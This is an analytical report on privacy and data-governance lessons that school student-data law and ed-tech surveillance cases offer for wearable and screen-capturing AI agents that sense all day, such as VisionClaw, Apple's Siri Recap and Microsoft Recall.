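# Data governance lessons from education technology for AI agents that sense all day

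## School data rules and AI agents that sense all day

A sensing agent is an AI system that takes in sound, images or screen content through much of the day and uses them to answer questions, give reminders or carry out tasks. It may run on a watch, glasses, a phone or a computer. The person who wears or operates it is its user. Anyone else whose speech, image or data it captures is a bystander, such as a colleague in a meeting, a child at the dinner table or a stranger in a queue.

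American schools went through an earlier version of this arrangement. During the 2010s they adopted software and laptops that logged what pupils wrote, searched for and did. Much of the data went to ed-tech vendors, the companies that supply schools with software or devices and handle pupils' data. Parents, legislators and regulators have argued over that data ever since, and the resulting statutes, settlements, court rulings and abandoned projects provide a fairly long record of which rules worked. However, the people observed were children in compulsory schooling, which limits how much of the record applies to adults with smart glasses.

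### From capture to action

A sensing agent uses microphones, cameras or screenshots to collect raw capture, meaning unprocessed audio and images. The device or a server keeps the last few seconds or minutes in a buffer so that the user can ask about something that just happened. Software then turns speech into a transcript and images into written descriptions. A language model condenses these into a summary, and the agent stores summaries, facts and preferences in long-term memory, often as text with a numerical index for searching by meaning.

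When the user asks a question, a retrieval step searches the agent's memory and passes the relevant entries to the model, along with current sensor data. Finally, to take an action, the model issues a structured request, known as a tool call, and other software sends the email, fills the shopping cart or turns off the light.

Transcripts, summaries, profiles, search indexes and inferred traits are derived records, and they can outlast the raw data they came from. For example, Apple's Siri Recap summarizes the day's conversations without storing the audio, according to Axios in *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026).

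In *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses, Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) sort systems into six levels: capture, reactive perception, contextual assistance, persistent state, governed action and embodied coupling, which extends the system to robots. They argue that responsibility changes once a system keeps a memory or has authority to act. A user who gets a wrong answer can ask again, but a false memory or an unauthorized purchase can affect the wearer and other people long after capture.

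### VisionClaw, an agent that perceives and acts

VisionClaw, an open-source research system from April 2026, connects Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses to two pieces of AI software (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Google's Gemini Live takes in live audio and images and replies in speech. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can browse the web, write email, manage files and search a stored memory. The camera delivers 24 frames a second, and a phone app compresses and forwards about one of them each second, along with audio in tenth-of-a-second slices. Gemini processes the audio without a separate transcription step, but the app still accumulates a transcript. When the wearer asks for a task, Gemini sends a tool call to OpenClaw, which runs on the wearer's computer or a private server. Gemini then speaks the result.

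In the laboratory, 12 participants did four tasks in three ways: with VisionClaw, with the glasses and Gemini Live but no ability to act, and with OpenClaw on a phone that had no view of the scene. They made a note from a receipt, drafted an email to a printed paper's author, looked up a book's rating and added the book to a shopping cart if the rating was high enough, and controlled a smart light bulb. VisionClaw was 13 to 37% faster than the alternatives, and participants found the tasks 7 to 46% less difficult with it. The sample is small, and in every pairwise comparison where the difference in time was statistically significant, the glasses that could not act were slower. On this evidence, the ability to act saved more time than constant perception did.

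Accuracy did not improve. Success rates were 85% with VisionClaw, 90% with the phone agent and 98% with the glasses alone, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 58% of the receipt notes were correct with VisionClaw, mainly because the system had trouble reading small objects. If an agent saves an incorrect note to long-term memory, the error persists.

Four of the researchers then used the system in their own lives in February and March 2026, logging 555 spoken requests over 55 person-days. Looking things up accounted for 30% of requests, shopping for 19%, saving notes and documents for 16%, email and messages for 14%, recall of past events for 12%, and control of devices and automated tasks for 9%. Each request triggered 3.2 software operations on average, and 39% of requests used the camera. This use was well short of the all-day sensing that "always-on" may suggest,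 since it came to 25.8 logged hours, or about 28 minutes per person per active day, and the agent acted only on a spoken request.

Other people still appear in these logs. One participant had not meant to record a casual conversation, but decided it was valuable and said "save this conversation to memory". The agent could save it because the microphone had been running throughout. When participants asked for background on the person they were about to meet, the agent checked the calendar and searched the web. One of the four participants had loaded years of Google, Facebook, ChatGPT and Evernote logs into the memory and could ask the agent when they had first met someone.

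Liu and colleagues found the wearer's own privacy less of a concern than they had expected because, they said, all data stayed under the user's control. That is hard to reconcile with their design, which streams audio and images to Google's service. They worried more about bystanders. They suggested that a person may tolerate someone's glasses recording but feel quite differently about an AI that might be identifying them and looking them up. They left that question to later studies and gave privacy as one reason for running the trial on themselves rather than on outside volunteers.

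### Why people want such agents

Memory is the most obvious attraction of an agent that senses all day. VisionClaw's users asked it what they had eaten that week, what was discussed in an earlier meeting and when they had last visited a place. They also cleared their email while brushing their teeth or walking to campus, and found this calmer than working at a screen.

The benefit can be larger for people with disabilities. Axios describes one Apple Watch feature that alerts deaf wearers to a doorbell or siren and another that displays what someone has just said as text. Liu and colleagues want to extend their system to older people and people with visual impairments, but have not yet tested it with either group. They also question perfect recall, because forgetting serves cognitive and emotional functions and nobody knows how an agent that forgets nothing would affect its user.

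A blunt rule on recording can prohibit recordings that other laws require. New Hampshire banned video recording in classrooms, but its legislators did not realize that federal law required schools to provide such recordings to some students with disabilities. *When schools rush to innovate* (Vance and Sexton, 2025) cites the ban as an example of a privacy law written in haste, without enough advice from the people who would have to apply it.

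### The rules that cover pupils' data

Schools adopted digital tools with little oversight of the data, and states responded with, by Vance and Sexton's count, more than 130 student privacy laws between 2013 and 2020. Two older federal statutes were already in force. The European Union instead passed one law covering everyone's data.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) protects students' school records. Parents can inspect the records and seek corrections, and schools need their consent to disclose the records, with a list of exceptions. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college. Under the regulations in the US Department of Education's *FERPA*, the law binds schools, colleges and education agencies that receive the Department's funds, and the Department handles complaints and enforcement. FERPA applies to vendors mostly through the schools that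 hire them.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) protects children under 13. It applies to commercial websites and online services that target children, and to other commercial operators that actually know they are collecting a child's personal information. With some exceptions, operators must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting this information. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* (2013) counts photographs, video and audio that contain a child's image or voice as personal information. Since a 2025 revision, it has also required operators to publish a data retention policy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule. The trade publication K-12 Dive reports that a school may consent in a parent's place, which is known as school authorization, if the vendor uses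 the data only for education.

California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), a 2014 law now called KOPIPA, puts duties directly on vendors to protect pupils from kindergarten through high school. It binds operators that know their service is used mainly for school purposes and that designed and marketed it for them. Under the statute's text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 22584*, these operators may not sell pupils' data, use it to target advertising or build profiles for purposes unrelated to school, and they must delete it at the school's request. General-audience services are exempt. The state's attorney general enforces the act through California's unfair competition law, as in the California Attorney General's *People v. Illuminate Education, Inc.* (2025), a complaint about a data breach that affected 49 school districts and millions of students. Frankfurt Kurnit's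 *When It Comes to Virtual Learning, Privacy Isn't as Easy as 2+2=4*, a law firm's survey from the period of pandemic home learning, counted 24 states that had copied the model.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, protects people of any age in the EU, in and out of school, with some extra safeguards for children. It binds companies, organizations and individuals that process personal data, and national data protection authorities enforce it. An important exemption for wearable devices covers an individual's purely personal or household activity, according to the regulation's text in *Chapter I*, reproduced by Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD. The European Commission's *What does the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) govern?* adds that any link to professional or commercial activity ends the exemption. A wearer who records a family dinner may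 therefore be exempt even though the company that processes the recording is not. Parts of the GDPR may soon change, but the negotiating position on amendments that member states agreed in October 2026 would keep the current definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### Pupils, users and bystanders

The three American laws do little for an adult recorded in a café by someone else's glasses. FERPA covers only the school's own records, SOPIPA exempts general-audience products, and COPPA covers only children under 13. Any lesson from schools would have to come from the experience behind these laws, and whether that experience applies depends on how similar the people in the two settings are.

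School software and AI agents that sense all day both observe people for long periods. *Privacy and Paternalism* (Creel and Dixit, 2022) describes pupils who spend hours a day on learning platforms and message their friends on school devices that come to feel like their own. School software also often keeps the data it collects. In 2016 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined 118 school software services and apps, and 78 of them kept data after students had graduated. Sensing agents create a similar incentive to keep data, since VisionClaw became more useful to its users as its memory filled.

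Parents and buyers of wearable devices both have little bargaining power. Some school districts require vendors to disclose their practices and let parents opt out, yet Creel and Dixit cite a survey in which only 55% of parents had received a disclosure and 32% said they could not opt their child out. Someone who buys a wearable device usually has to accept the company's standard terms or go without the device, and bystanders never see any terms.

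A school platform also puts a vendor between the people using it. Creel and Dixit explain why this matters using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's definition of privacy as "contextual integrity", which means that information should flow in the way that people in a given setting expect. Each flow has a subject, a sender, a recipient, a type of information and a principle that governs how the information may travel. Suppose a pupil tells a friend on a Saturday evening that she feels low, using a school messaging platform that scans for signs of depression. The platform's operator becomes a recipient, and it may alert her parents, her school or the police. On the telephone, only the friend would have known. Similarly, if the two talk face to face and one of them wears a sensing agent, a company may receive the words as well.

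The comparison is weaker in other respects. Pupils are minors, and the law requires them to attend school. An adult user chooses the device, benefits from it and can take it off. School data rules protect pupils from decisions other people made for them. If a legislature copied those rules for adult users, it could override decisions the users made for themselves.

Creel and Dixit describe two views of who should decide about a child's privacy. In the paternalist view, responsible adults choose for the child, who has no privacy from them. In the other, a child needs room away from surveillance to develop her own judgment and form real friendships, so adults need a significant reason to watch her. American law mostly follows the first view, and parents and schools can consent to data collection on a pupil's behalf. Nobody can consent that way for an adult bystander, so the arrangement has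 no obvious counterpart on a train or in an office.

In education, the school district also stands between the vendor and the students. It can refuse a contract, negotiate its terms and tell the vendor to delete data. It may do these things badly, but it is an identifiable body with some leverage. In the consumer market, there is usually no such body between a company and the people its device records.

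Bystanders to a sensing agent have more in common with pupils than its users do. Like pupils, bystanders did not choose the device or accept the vendor's terms, and they have little power to stop the collection. In some ways they are worse off. A pupil's parents know which school to ask, whereas a passenger on a train may never learn that a recording exists, let alone which company holds it. Bystanders may also get nothing in return, while pupils get some schooling from the software. On the other hand, many encounters with a stranger's smart glasses are short, and a passer-by can often move away. People who share a home or workplace with a user are in a position much closer to that of pupils. A partner, a colleague in the same daily meetings or the user's own child may be within range of the microphone for years, and could not avoid it without avoiding the user.

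## What counts as a record

Suppose a colleague mentions over lunch that she will have an operation in March, and someone at the table is wearing a sensing agent. The raw capture is the sound of her voice. Software may turn it into a transcript, and then into a summary such as "discussed cover for a March absence". It may add both to an index so the user can later search for "who is away in spring". It may also produce an inference that nobody stated, such as that she is seriously ill.

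Legal rights often depend on which of these counts as a record. FERPA's rights to inspect and correct data, for example, apply only to education records. If a law treated only audio as a record, a company could delete the audio and keep the summary, and the colleague would have no rights over the summary under that law.

### The meaning of "maintained"

Under FERPA, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines a record as information "recorded in any way", including handwriting and print. According to the eCFR, an education record must also relate directly to a student and be maintained by a school or someone acting for the school.

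In *Owasso Independent School District No. I–011 v. Falvo* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what "maintain" means. Kristja Falvo's three children attended schools near Tulsa, Oklahoma, where teachers asked pupils to mark each other's work and sometimes call out the scores. Falvo said this embarrassed her children, and sued when the district refused to ban it. A federal appeals court held that a paper became an education record as soon as another pupil marked it, which made the marking an unlawful disclosure.

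The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It reasoned that to maintain something is to preserve or retain it, which pupils do not do when they handle a paper for a few moments while the teacher reads out the answers. Pupils also do not act for the school as a teacher or administrator does. The Court noted that a school must log who asks to see education records and offer parents a hearing if they dispute the contents, and it doubted that Congress wanted hearings over every spelling test.

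The Court held only that a mark on a pupil's paper falls outside FERPA at least until the teacher collects the paper and enters the mark in a grade book. It did not decide whether the law covers papers that pupils have handed in, or the grade book itself. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but objected to the Court's suggestion that education records are only those kept by a central custodian, such as a registrar. FERPA exempts teachers' private notes, and Scalia thought the exemption would be pointless if nothing outside the central files counted as a record. His objection matters for sensing agents, whose data may be spread over a watch, a phone and a cloud service, because a vendor could avoid a rule that covered only central archives by not keeping one.

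Private notes do not count as education records if the author keeps them in their sole possession, uses them only as a personal memory aid and reveals them to nobody except a temporary substitute. AACRAO's *Ask the FERPA Professors*, an advice column from the association of college registrars, gives the example of a counselor who writes down how a student behaved. The notes are exempt while the counselor keeps them private, but become an education record once the counselor shows them to anyone other than a substitute.

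### When school video becomes a record

Cameras capture bystanders. The federal *Forum Guide to the Privacy of Student Information* (NCES, 2006) advised that a video of a fight is part of the record of the students who fought, while other students in the shot are "set dressing" and not covered. Schools remained unsure when they could share footage of several students, since a person's likeness normally counts as identifying information. The Department of Education addressed the question in its *Letter to Wachter* (2017) and later in more detailed guidance. William J. Zee of the law firm Barley Snyder, quoted in *Bringing photos and video into focus under FERPA* (Dissent, 2018), found that the later guidance did not depart much from the letter.

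Under the U.S. Department of Education's guidance *When is a photo or video of a student an education record*, whether a video relates directly to a student depends on context. It does if the school uses it to discipline the student, if it shows the student being hurt, falling ill or breaking the law, or if the person filming meant to focus on the student. It also does if it contains personal information from the student's education record, as in a recording of a staff meeting about one student's grades. A close-up of a basketball game focuses on the players, not the spectators behind them.

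A copy of an image can also be an education record when the original is not. If a parent photographs two students fighting at a football game, the photograph is not an education record, because the school does not maintain it. If the parent gives the school a copy and the school puts it in the students' disciplinary files, the copy is an education record. A single video can also be the record of several people. Clark Hill's *Letter to Hage* (2023), a digest of another Department letter, explains that surveillance footage is not generally an education record, but footage of a fight is the record of each student the school disciplined for it. By the same logic, a summary of a conversation relates to everyone whose words or affairs it describes, regardless of who owns the device.

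### How Siri Recap and Live Rewind work

In September 2026, Apple announced Audio Intelligence, a set of listening features for its newest watches. Two of them turn speech into text. Siri Recap summarizes conversations through the day, and Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech. Developers received both in a test version of watchOS 27.3 on November 3 (Six Colors, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*, 2026). *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) still listed them as forthcoming on November 22. Apple does not plan to offer them in the EU at first, and they are not available in China.

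The wearer must turn on Siri Recap and can limit it to certain hours or places. A small AI model on the watch then detects whether people are talking nearby. The model does not transcribe speech, according to Apple's privacy paper, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work*. If people are talking, the watch buffers audio in what Apple calls the Secure Exclave, a part of the chip that the operating system and apps cannot read. It then encrypts the audio and sends it to a matching exclave on the user's iPhone. The phone transcribes the speech, deletes the audio and condenses the transcript to less than half its length, removing filler words, repetition and signs of tone but keeping the topics.

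The condensed text then goes, encrypted, to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running AI models on servers designed to keep nothing from a request. According to Fortuna's *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, calendar entries, whatever media is playing and rough locations such as "home" or "grocery store" go with it, but GPS coordinates do not. Six Colors reports that the filter for sensitive personal information runs on these servers. If so, that information leaves the phone before the software removes it. In June, Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute approach to partners' clouds, including Google's, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Apple's description of Siri Recap does not specify whose data centers are used to write the summaries.

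The finished summary returns to the phone and appears in the Siri app. The user can edit it, save it or export it to other apps, and can have unsaved summaries deleted automatically after up to seven days. If the user syncs through iCloud with the required security settings, the copies are end-to-end encrypted and Apple does not hold the keys.

With Live Rewind, the wearer double-presses the watch's crown, the watch chimes and shows an animation, and the phone transcribes the last 15 seconds of speech. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. Because the feature retrieves speech from before the button press, the watch must already be buffering audio before it chimes.

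Neither feature labels speakers, even as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", although a name that someone says aloud may appear in the summary. Siri Recap favors conversations that include the wearer, based on signals such as how long and how intelligibly people speak, and it pauses when the wearer is listening to something through headphones. It will also summarize a lecturer in a quiet room. Apple excludes users under 18 from both features, but describes no equivalent protection for a child who talks to an adult wearing the watch.

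### Apple's claim that no recording exists

Apple says there is nothing to share, forward or hand over on request "because no recording exists". Its argument is roughly that a recording is stored audio, and the devices keep none. In this account, raw audio stays in hardware that the user, apps and Apple cannot read, and the devices delete it as soon as they have processed it. Only a brief summary remains, comparable to notes someone might jot down after a conversation.

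Apple's account of the hardware is credible, but outsiders have yet to confirm much of it. Fortuna, who extracts data from Apple devices professionally, expects that a forensic search would find no audio file if the design works as described. Fortuna considers this a real advance over smart speakers that send audio clips to a server, but thinks any promise of "no access" needs verification. The evidence on the servers is also incomplete. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) audits four AI systems, including Private Cloud Compute, using their public documentation. It credits Apple with publishing measurements of its server software and commissioning an independent examination, but that examination covered how Apple provisions the servers, not how the AI service behaves.

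If the hardware works as described, the buffer holds audio only briefly, much as the pupils in *Owasso* held each paper for a few moments. In that case, nobody maintains the audio in the Court's sense, and the school precedent supports Apple on that point.

FERPA's definition gives much less support to the idea that only stored audio counts. In *Audio Intelligence*, a collection of reactions to the launch, Tsai (2026) quotes the blogger Dr. Drang, who asked whether a transcription isn't also a type of saving. Under FERPA it would be, because the definition covers records in any medium. Apple also says that Siri Recap produces no transcript, but according to its technical description, the phone makes one and sends a condensed version to the cloud. Apple can still fairly claim that Siri Recap never gives the user a full transcript. Live Rewind, however, can give the user someone's exact words,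 and the user can save them.

The comparison with handwritten notes is the best part of Apple's case. Apple says the features are meant to "jog your memory", which is close to FERPA's exemption for a personal memory aid, and a private summary on the wearer's phone looks much like the counselor's private notes. However, the counselor pays attention to the conversation and decides what to write down. Siri Recap takes notes on conversations throughout the hours the wearer has scheduled, including conversations the wearer would never have thought to write down. The user can also export the summaries to other apps, which makes them easy to pass on, and the school rule would treat them as records once they were passed on.

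A summary can also expose much of what the audio would. If the colleague at lunch wants to keep her operation private, the topic is far more sensitive than the sound of her voice, and summaries are designed to preserve the topic. Apple's filter is meant to omit financial data, government identifiers, passwords and similar material. Apple does not list health information among its examples, and it warns that the filter may miss things.

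Apple cautions that summaries may omit or misunderstand important details, and advises users to check anything important with the people involved. Deleting the audio protects the colleague from someone playing back her words, but it also removes the best evidence for settling a disagreement about what she said. Without speaker labels, a reader may also attribute a remark to the wrong person. FERPA, by contrast, gives parents a hearing when they think a record is inaccurate.

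Apple's own staff use an internal tool called Myna to summarize business meetings. Apple's *Myna Third-Party Participant Notice*, dated May 2026, explains the terms to outsiders. Myna stores no audio, and it makes its transcripts and summaries on the employee's device without sending them to a server. Even so, other participants receive notice beforehand, can object and have the tool turned off, and can ask to see, change or delete what the summary contains about them. Myna's summaries name the speakers and serve a company's business, so stronger rights make some sense there. But the notice shows that Apple thinks other people still have an interest in a summary when no audio is kept. Under its terms for Siri Recap, Apple places no such duties on the wearer of a watch and only asks users to be considerate.

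Record rules for sensing agents should apply once software saves a transcript, summary, index entry or inference for later use, even if no audio is kept. The rules need not cover a buffer that the software constantly overwrites, though using one may still require consent, which is a separate issue.

The main objection to such a broad definition is the burden it would create, which persuaded the Court in *Owasso*. If every marked paper were a record, teachers would have to log access to all of them. Similarly, a wearer whose saved summaries all counted as records might have to answer requests from everyone they had spoken to that week. That burden is unreasonable for an individual but much lighter for the vendor, whose software can log access and carry out deletions automatically. So it makes sense to put most of the duties on the vendor, which designs the system, and to expect more of wearers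 when they share a summary or use it at work.

### Microsoft Recall and the search index

Recall, a feature of Windows, saves screenshots of what the user does and makes them searchable. The screenshots stay on the computer, so Recall does keep a recording. A single screenshot can also yield a machine-readable copy of its text, a numerical entry for searching by meaning, and a summary. Chung and Badhe treat these as separate objects, so an examiner who has found the screenshot may not have found everything made from it.

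Microsoft redesigned Recall in 2024, changing how users opt in, how the system isolates the data and who can access it. In the documentation Chung and Badhe reviewed, up to July 2026, users could filter out specific apps and websites, the system restricted access by account and through a protected enclave, and Microsoft specified how long it would keep different kinds of data. Microsoft also states that it does not store or analyze the screenshots in the cloud. Some related data can take other routes, including requests for information about web pages, screenshots that users attach to feedback, diagnostic reports and an export option for users in the European Economic Area.

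A searchable archive undermines the school rule about people in the background. A school that films a basketball game can usually tell who the focus is, but the user of a searchable archive can choose the focus months later. Suppose a friend's message appears on the screen for a few seconds in May. It may be irrelevant to what the user is doing then, but it becomes the main subject when the user searches for the friend's name in November. The friend may never have used Recall and would not know about the search. Protection that began only when someone became the focus would come too late to be useful, which is another reason to apply record rules as soon as the material is stored.

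### What on-device processing solves

A device that processes data locally does not routinely send it to a company's servers, where employees or hackers might reach it. Chung and Badhe accept this benefit but argue that local processing determines only where the computing happens. An assistant can still combine data from several apps, store what it infers and use it in a message, all on one laptop. A user who lets it read the calendar may not intend it to combine a calendar entry with a private email. In one of their invented test cases, the user's personal mail contains a fact about medical leave, and the assistant fails if that fact has any effect on its notes for a work meeting.

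Local storage also leaves the data open to people who can get into the device. Chung and Badhe mention abuse survivors who share a device with someone else, employees whose administrators can review what a work computer has captured, and journalists, doctors and lawyers whom the authorities may compel to open a local index. Encryption between the device and the cloud doesn't protect any of them from this kind of access.

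Besides Private Cloud Compute and Recall, Chung and Badhe examined the software Apple and Google provide for apps to use AI models on a phone. They graded each of the four systems from 0 to 3 on five points, such as how far it limits the data it draws on and how it governs what it stores. All four scored 1 for limiting access to data and 1 for restraining inferences, because their documentation describes only coarse boundaries. Chung and Badhe could not grade any of them on whether users receive proper notice when the AI calls a tool or sends data elsewhere. Private Cloud Compute and Recall received identical grades throughout, including a 2 for retention, although Apple's servers are supposed to keep nothing and Recall keeps screenshots by design. A good retention grade therefore shows that a company has specified its rules, not that it stores little.

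These grades are modest evidence. Chung and Badhe based them on documents and ran no tests. The top grade requires test results that companies had not published, so a low grade may be due more to unpublished results than to missing protections. Both also work for Google, which makes one of the systems. Their central argument follows from what a local assistant can do, so it does not depend on the grades.

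A wearable prototype from the University of Maryland answers spoken questions without using a cloud service. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable* (Tussa, Heredia and Roy, 2025) describes a 30-gram device that hooks over the ear and contains a camera, a microphone and a speaker. When the wearer says "hey dotty", it records the question, takes a single photograph if the question calls for one, and sends the recording and any photograph to a paired phone. The phone runs speech recognition, a small language model and a model that describes images. In internal tests on an iPhone 14, answers took about two to three seconds.

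Battery life limited how long the device could listen. To last 24 hours, it could draw only about 8 milliamps on average, but listening for the wake phrase drew 80 to 100, which would drain the battery in about two hours. Tussa and colleagues therefore designed it for short sessions, such as a half-hour walk, with the device asleep the rest of the time. This happens to limit what the device captures, but a better battery would remove that restriction.

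The phone app still keeps encrypted records: transcripts, numerical representations of them and descriptions of scenes. The team is also developing software to judge which moments are important enough to archive. They had not yet run a study with outside users. They thought the device felt unobtrusive in public, partly because it looks like an ordinary ear accessory, but they acknowledged that it was still somewhat unclear when it was capturing data. They suggested that a future version might signal this with a light or a vibration, though only the light would help bystanders.

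## What continuous monitoring of students recorded and achieved

How much a sensing agent records depends largely on what starts the recording. Monitoring on suspicion starts when someone has reason to check a particular person or device, such as a report that a laptop is missing. Event-triggered monitoring starts with a specified event, such as an exam or a spoken wake phrase. Continuous monitoring runs all the time, and people or software search the results for anything important.

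The three approaches can overlap. Live Rewind, for instance, waits for a button press but relies on continuous buffering. School monitoring software sends an alert only when it detects something worrying, but it has to scan everything students write to find it. American schools and colleges have tried all three approaches, and each has led to a lawsuit.

### The Lower Merion laptops

The Lower Merion School District, near Philadelphia, issued Apple laptops to all 2,300 students at its two high schools. The district could track the laptops remotely with a program that took webcam photographs and screenshots. It intended to use the program when it suspected a laptop was missing, to help staff find it.

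Blake Robbins, a 15-year-old student, said he learned of the program when an assistant principal confronted him with a photograph from his laptop's webcam. He and his parents sued in February 2010. Their lawyer said the laptop had photographed Robbins 400 times in two weeks, sometimes while he slept, according to eSchool News' *Pa. school district settles webcam spy lawsuits for $610K* (2010). Robbins said he had never reported the laptop missing.

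The district disabled the program, suspended two employees who oversaw it and hired lawyers and computer specialists to investigate. The investigators found that the system had stored more than 56,000 images in less than two years, most of them from missing laptops (*Lower Merion settles webcam lawsuit*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2010). They blamed poor planning and lax oversight, and found no proof that employees had intentionally spied on students. Staff sometimes accidentally left the tracking on for months after locating a laptop (*$610,000 settlement in Lower Merion webcam suit*, 6abc).

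In October 2010 the district agreed to pay $610,000 to settle with Robbins and a second student. According to WHYY's *$610,000 settlement ends laptop spying case*, $175,000 was for Robbins, $10,000 for the other student and $425,000 for their lawyer. The district also gave up the program. The settlement left open whether the photographs were lawful, but the case shows how monitoring on suspicion can become continuous, because Lower Merion started recording for a plausible reason without a reliable way to stop. A sensing agent that starts recording when a meeting begins also needs to stop automatically, since its user may forget to turn it off.

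### A room scan before an exam

Cleveland State University used event-triggered monitoring for online exams. Its two proctoring products, Respondus and Honorlock, prompted students to scan the room with their cameras before starting and used AI to check for suspicious activity during the exam. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, filed a complaint in December 2020 against five proctoring services, including Honorlock, over "invasive" and "deceptive" data collection.

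In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio considered a room scan by a human proctor. In January 2021, Ogletree, a chemistry student, had objected to a syllabus notice about such checks, and the professor had removed the notice. Two hours before an exam that February, the university's testing office wrote that a proctor would check the student's surroundings. Ogletree replied that confidential tax documents were lying around the room and there was no time to secure them.

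Ogletree's mother and two siblings were at home, and the bedroom was the only suitable place to take the exam. The scan lasted less than a minute, perhaps only 10 to 20 seconds. Other students taking an exam could see these scans, and the university's vendor kept the recording.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, which includes public universities. Cleveland State argued that room scans were routine, that cameras were in general use and that nobody had forced Ogletree to comply. Judge J. Philip Calabrese held that the scan was still a search, since the government is not entitled to look inside a home merely because the technology is common.

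The judge weighed the privacy interest, the character of the intrusion, the university's need and the scan's effectiveness to decide whether the search was reasonable. He accepted that the scan was minimally intrusive and that preventing cheating was a legitimate aim, but the university used scans inconsistently, had other safeguards and offered little evidence that scans worked. He ruled for Ogletree in August 2022 and granted a permanent injunction that December, but declined to extend it to other students.

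The university appealed, and the appeal ended on December 4, 2023, according to the court docket on PacerMonitor. The ruling no longer has legal force, and the constitutional question remains open. In *The Constitution and Online Exams*, Benne says the ruling lost its force for procedural reasons.

Even if the ruling had survived, it would not have bound a private company or a person wearing smart glasses, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. But the judge's question of whether there is evidence that a system achieves its purpose applies to any kind of recording. He also noted that courts give schoolchildren less privacy than adults because the children are minors in the school's temporary custody. By that reasoning, adult bystanders have a stronger claim to privacy than pupils.

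### Software that scans accounts and screens

The most common form of continuous monitoring covers what students type, search for and store. A district buys a service and gives the vendor access through software on school laptops, a browser extension or the students' school accounts. The vendor's software scans emails, documents, searches and sometimes social media for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. When it finds something, it sends school staff an alert with the student's name and the flagged material.

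In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that offer these services. Twelve advertised monitoring around the clock and outside school, and ten said they used AI to flag activity. Five monitored at least some activity on computers or phones that students owned, and six monitored some activity on personal accounts. Four gave individual students "wellness" or "risk" scores. O'Daffer and colleagues noted that students who have only a school device, such as those from poorer families, are probably monitored most heavily.

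*As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) cites two surveys that found monitoring is widespread. In one, 88% of teachers said their school used some form of activity monitoring. In the other, 42% said it continued off campus.

It is often unclear who reads the flagged material. Only six of the 14 vendors said they had staff who review automated alerts. A GoGuardian (2021) product sheet offered review as an optional service, with staff available at any hour to check alerts about "active planning". O'Daffer and colleagues listed Gaggle, another large vendor, as having no human review team, but Jackson (2026), in *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, describes hourly paid Gaggle moderators who read students' messages day and night. Company websites may leave such details out. Parents are unlikely to find the answer in what vendors publish if researchers cannot.

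A pending case in Arizona shows that this software can capture text a student never sends or saves. The Marana Unified School District requires students to open a school-managed Google account and monitors their activity with Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly. *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a student, N. M., who used a school laptop to draft an email to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed and deleted several jokes. One, which he read aloud to his mother but never sent or saved, was about shooting up the school unless his grade improved.

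The software captured N. M.'s joke even though he deleted it, and the principal called within an hour. His mother explained the context, but the school suspended him. The family's appeals failed, and *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District* is now before a state trial court. Dunn thinks N. M. has a strong case because the Supreme Court limited schools' power over off-campus speech in *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021). But that decision left schools some power to respond to threats, and the outcome may depend largely on whether a deleted joke counts as a threat.

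People often type things they decide not to send. Software that records keystrokes or screens can save those drafts, and the writer may have to answer for them. An agent that takes frequent screenshots poses the same risk. An agent that listens extends the risk to half-serious remarks, including those of bystanders.

### What the alerts contained

Vendors rarely publish how often their alerts are wrong, so most available figures come from journalists. The Associated Press obtained data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. Lurye (2025) reports in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in 10 months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues. More than 200 were false alarms from homework. Gaggle also flagged photographs from an art class as nudity and automatically deleted them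 from the students' accounts, but backup copies showed that the flags were mistaken. The district said it later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. They called the monitoring a dragnet search of every student without suspicion, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that student journalists found that Gaggle, the district's monitoring tool, missed test messages about self-harm. In April 2024 the district had told the journalists it would exempt them from monitoring, but it kept monitoring them. It has asked the court to dismiss the case. By October 2025 the district had stopped using Gaggle, according to court documents, but The Lawrence Times reports that it switched to an AI tool that seems similar.

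In another district, Gaggle issued alerts on nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrollment, between October 2023 and October 2024. The share was about one in four at the district's arts school, according to an Associated Press investigation that reported both figures and is reproduced in Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One student at the arts school had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

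A New York Times investigation found similar problems at a Missouri school. Students there told the newspaper that the software had flagged messages about hunting trips and historical research on the Ku Klux Klan, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024).

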